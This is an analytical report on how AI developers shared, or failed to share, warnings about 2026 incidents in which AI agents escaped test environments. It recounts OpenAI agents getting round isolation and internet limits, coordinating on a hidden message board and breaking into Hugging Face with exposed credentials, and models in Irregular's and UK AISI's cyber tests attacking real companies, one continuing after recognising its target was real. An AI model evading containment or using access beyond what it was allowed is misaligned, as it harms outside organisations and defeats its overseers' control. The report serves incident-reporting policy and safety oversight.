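| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | First signs in late May, link to Hugging Face on 20 July | 20 July, after Hugging Face had detected the attack itself | With the public | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
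| Anthropic models in Irregular's tests | From April | 24 July | 27 July, later for one of three organisations | With the public | 30 July |
| OpenAI models in Irregular's tests | – | 29 July, from Irregular | By 4 August | With the public | 4 August |
| Meta model in Irregular's tests | – | Probably late July, from Irregular | – | With the public | 5 August |
| Google model in Irregular's tests | May | Late July, from Irregular | By 18 September | With the public | 18 September |
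| OpenAI and Anthropic models in UK AISI's tests | After 25 July | OpenAI on 3 August, from UK AISI | – | 3 August, by UK AISI | 4 August |

None of the developers' posts describes a private warning to a rival. OpenAI (2026) reports that it heard privately about other developers' incidents from the testers. Irregular told it about related cases at other laboratories, and UK AISI told it about another developer's model.

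The Hugging Face intrusion had the longest build-up. OpenAI was testing an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol with reduced safeguards. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways around both restrictions and then broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to their test. Two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated. *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) summarises their findings that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the intrusion.

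OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that in late May an internal team saw agents leaving one another messages and reaching the internet. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Responders traced it to the agents' improvised message board, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue, according to the company's technical report. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken control of a piece of shared software. OpenAI took the software offline, told its maker about the flaw the next day, and resumed testing on 7 July. The agents reached the internet again on 8 July.

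Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The leaders responsible for the July response didn't know about the message board, although other employees had already seen it.

### One contractor and four developers

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) names Irregular, the contractor also involved in Meta's and Google's incidents. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that all three Anthropic cases came from the same configuration error as Meta's. The models' task was to break into a fictional company in an environment that was supposed to be sealed but was connected to the internet. In one test, the fictional company had the same name as a real website, and some models attacked the website instead.

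Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the incidents disclosed later to the same underlying issue that Anthropic announced on 30 July. The four developers' cases are therefore closer to one failure that affected four customers than to four separate failures.

Anthropic's earliest incidents date from April and Google's from May. A prompt warning in April might have prevented Google's, but an agreement to report known incidents would not have produced one, because neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the environment was online. The two affected organisations that Anthropic first reached hadn't noticed the intrusions either.

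An agreement to look for such incidents might have caught these sooner. Anthropic found six affected runs among 141,006. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) says the company had generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts. A random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six, and a 10% sample about a 47% chance. When Anthropic searched all the runs in July, it found the three incidents by the second day. A common evaluation protocol could require a full search after every round of tests, and a check beforehand that the environment is sealed.

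Sharing would make such searches more useful, because only one company would have to notice the problem. Suppose each of the four developers had six affected runs and checked a random tenth of its transcripts. Each would have a 47% chance of finding an affected run, but the chance that at least one of them would is about 92%.

### Which route would have carried the warning soonest

Once Anthropic had identified its incidents on 24 July, it could have passed the news on in several ways.

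| Route | Earliest date | Who would hear | Who might not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise warning from Anthropic | 24 July | Its partner | Irregular's other customers |
| Irregular as hub | 27 July, when Anthropic told it | Irregular's customers | Developers that use other testers |
| Notice to all six FMF members | 24 July | All four affected developers, Amazon and Microsoft | Irregular, UK AISI, smaller developers |
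| Public post | 30 July, when Anthropic published | Anyone | – |

A pairwise warning would have been quick, but Anthropic would have needed to know which of its rivals used Irregular to warn the right ones. A group-wide notice wouldn't have required that information, and it could have reached OpenAI five days before Irregular contacted the company on 29 July. Irregular says it usually completes an evaluation in 48 to 72 hours, so five days is long enough for at least one more.

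But only Irregular could repair the environment for every customer at once. The most useful message was therefore the one Anthropic sent to Irregular on 27 July, and the delay that mattered most was the three days before it. Anthropic could have sent a short warning on 23 July, when it first saw signs of trouble and stopped its own cyber evaluations.

So the contractor is probably the best hub for reports of a fault in its own system. A group-wide notice is better when the fault is in common practice, such as telling a model that it has no internet access without checking, because companies with other contractors may be making the same mistake.

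Irregular passed the news to OpenAI within two days, and Complex's *Google's Gemini AI Reportedly Hacked Three Companies During Security Tests* quotes a representative as saying that "all relevant labs were notified in late July". Developers shouldn't count on such quick notice every time, since a contractor that has made a mistake risks losing customers by announcing it. Their contracts could require the contractor to warn every customer within a day and send a copy of the warning to a body that doesn't depend on the contractor for income.

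A shared tester can also spread a failure to several developers. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) notes that several leading laboratories trusted the same startup. If four developers had used four separately built environments, one configuration error would have affected only one developer.

### What earlier warnings from OpenAI might have changed

Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's public notice of 21 July and told Irregular four days after that. If OpenAI had sent a warning on 27 June and Anthropic had reacted at the same speed, Irregular would have heard by 3 July instead of 27 July. If OpenAI had sent it on 26 May, Irregular would have heard by 1 June. Both dates would have been too late to prevent Anthropic's April incidents and, in all likelihood, Google's in May. A warning on either date might have prevented Meta's incident or OpenAI's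 own incident at Irregular, depending on when those happened.

It is less clear that sharing among developers would have protected Hugging Face, which is not an FMF member. OpenAI's technical report shows that in May its agents had already used exposed login credentials belonging to Hugging Face users. The July intrusion also began with exposed credentials, so a direct warning in May could have prompted Hugging Face to find and cancel them, but it is unclear whether anyone at OpenAI knew about the May activity at the time. An agreement would have to cover warnings to affected outsiders as well as to rivals.

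The best example of pairwise sharing came after the attack. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an unknown AI agent had broken in. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials and had seen the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this was how OpenAI learned it was responsible.

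If OpenAI and Hugging Face had compared records on 17 July, OpenAI might have stopped its agents three days earlier, before they gained administrator access to one of its own research clusters on 19 July. The comparison would have helped only if Hugging Face had already found the server name, and it isn't known when Hugging Face found it.

A warning can also arrive in time and fail to prevent an incident. UK AISI started its test on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's public notice about agents escaping a sealed environment. AISI had given the models internet access so that they could download tools, but hadn't told them exactly how they could use it. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic then took actions outside the test's boundaries. The notice didn't prevent this different problem, which arose in an open environment. More detailed guidance on setting boundaries might have prevented it, and Anthropic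 published some on 31 August.

The UK AISI test also shows how one developer's incident can contribute to another's. Two of the 19 events involved OpenAI's model, and in one the model used a credential that another developer's agent had left exposed online. UK AISI noticed the activity on 28 July, contained it within about an hour, and told OpenAI six days later.

### Three reasons for silence

A company may fail to report an incident because it doesn't know about it, prefers not to disclose it, or has no one it is obliged to tell. A reporting agreement can address only the last two reasons.

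Lack of knowledge explains most of the silence about Irregular's tests, the part from April until late July. After that, Google chose not to disclose the incidents. Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test* reports that Irregular informed Google in late July, but that Google confirmed the incidents only after questions from The Wall Street Journal. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* places the confirmation on a Friday, which was 18 September, about seven weeks after Irregular informed Google.

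Google had told the affected companies and federal authorities. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that Google saw no need for public disclosure because the intrusions had caused the companies no harm. Google also said that the model had stopped each time it recognised real systems. The lack of public disclosure probably didn't lead to another incident, since Irregular had already repaired the fault. But other developers lost the chance to compare Google's model with one of Anthropic's, which had continued after recognising that its target was real.

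Meta's incident also reached the public through the press. Mann reported it from unnamed sources in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*. Meta confirmed it in a statement that *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (Huo, 2026) describes as brief and vague. Meta may have been preparing its own announcement, so its case is weaker evidence of withholding than Google's seven weeks.

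OpenAI's early signs belong partly to the third group. Sharing through the FMF is voluntary, and even the later intrusion fell below California's reporting threshold, so the June alert almost certainly didn't trigger a duty to tell anyone. The signs also belong partly to the first group, because the employees who saw the message board hadn't made its importance clear to the people in charge. A reporting agreement would need to specify whose knowledge starts the reporting period. If the period starts only when senior managers understand an incident, a company with poor internal communication has more time to report than a well-run one.

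The developers' posts don't mention the FMF channel, although all four developers belong to the FMF and the incidents seem to fall within its categories. Anthropic says OpenAI's public disclosure prompted its review, and it publicly encouraged other laboratories to check their tests. OpenAI says Irregular told it about the incident there. This suggests that the channel played little part in these discoveries, but companies could have used it confidentially.

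### The case for a common definition and shared evidence

The developers didn't agree on what made an incident worth reporting. Anthropic disclosed intrusions that the victims hadn't noticed, while Google considered the lack of harm a reason not to publish. Even the OECD's AI incident monitor, which uses AI to write its entries, described the Meta case inconsistently. *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) counts the changes to the other company's systems as harm to property, but *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) says no damage occurred.

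A developer's classification of its own incidents can also change. On 30 July, Anthropic considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure (a failure to make models behave as intended). A month later, it also identified two alignment problems, including the models' willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. If only alignment failures had to be reported, Anthropic might have decided in July that it had nothing to report.

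A better trigger would be any unauthorised action by a model on a real outside system, whatever the cause or damage. Each incident report could then record separately whether the model broke out, found an open connection or misused access it was supposed to have. ComplexDiscovery argues that these are distinct failures that call for different responses. Companies still need a common definition to sort the cases consistently. This trigger would not cover OpenAI's message board if no agent had yet reached an outside system, so developers would need a second category for near misses.

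Shared evidence would help because the accounts are hard to reconcile. Irregular stresses that models received the internal addresses of their intended targets, while Anthropic stresses that its prompt didn't limit where to search. Irregular describes one instance of a model moving on to a second website, whereas press accounts of Google's case include two further companies. Both could be right, but checking would require transcripts from several developers.

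Other researchers had to ask for such evidence in public. Forlini (2026), in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, reports that John Schulman, chief scientist of the rival developer Thinking Machines, asked OpenAI on X for a detailed transcript, partly to learn whether the agent in charge knew about the hacking. OpenAI published its technical report 36 days after its first notice.

The first notice was enough to start Anthropic's search, even without those details. Anthropic used the details OpenAI published to build simulations of the Hugging Face incident. In these simulations, a model deliberately trained in flawed environments tried to break out and attack simulated outside systems, while Anthropic's public models didn't misbehave to the same degree. A reporting agreement could therefore ask for a short warning within a day or two and evidence later.

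Transcripts can expose victims' data and methods of attack. Anthropic promised to release one lightly redacted transcript but held back others to protect the affected organisations. Irregular recommends agreeing in advance on how to share transcripts. One option is to let an outside investigator read the full records and give developers only the findings. The investigator would need control over the scope of the investigation. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at 7 to 13 July, which left out the warning signs in May and June.

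Some politicians want more than a voluntary agreement. In an August letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure obligations. Testing standards and containment requirements would address the main cause of silence at Irregular, which disclosure obligations alone would not.

### How much weight the cases can bear

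These incidents provide fewer independent examples than the number of companies suggests. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned after Anthropic's announcement that two disclosures in nine days don't establish an industry pattern. Several more disclosures followed, but most traced back to the same contractor.

The record also depends on who looked for incidents and what they chose to publish. A developer that never searched its transcripts has no incidents to report, and would appear safer than Anthropic. The record is also still changing. In September, Engadget mentioned a newly disclosed case from May, in which OpenAI's agents intruded into RubyGems, a software-sharing service. A list drawn up in August would have omitted both that case and Google's.

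The independent evidence has gaps too. METR and Redwood covered only one week, so the account of what OpenAI's staff knew in May and June is mostly OpenAI's own. Simon notes that the full transcripts remain sealed, and that the investigators warned their automated tools might have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated.

The weakest assumption in the calculations above is that other companies would have reacted to an early warning as quickly as Anthropic did in July. By then, OpenAI's agents had broken into a well-known company and the story was public. In June, the only facts available for a warning were that some agents were leaving notes for one another and scanning an internal network. OpenAI's own responders had that information on 27 June and let the test continue, so a rival reading a short summary might well have done nothing.
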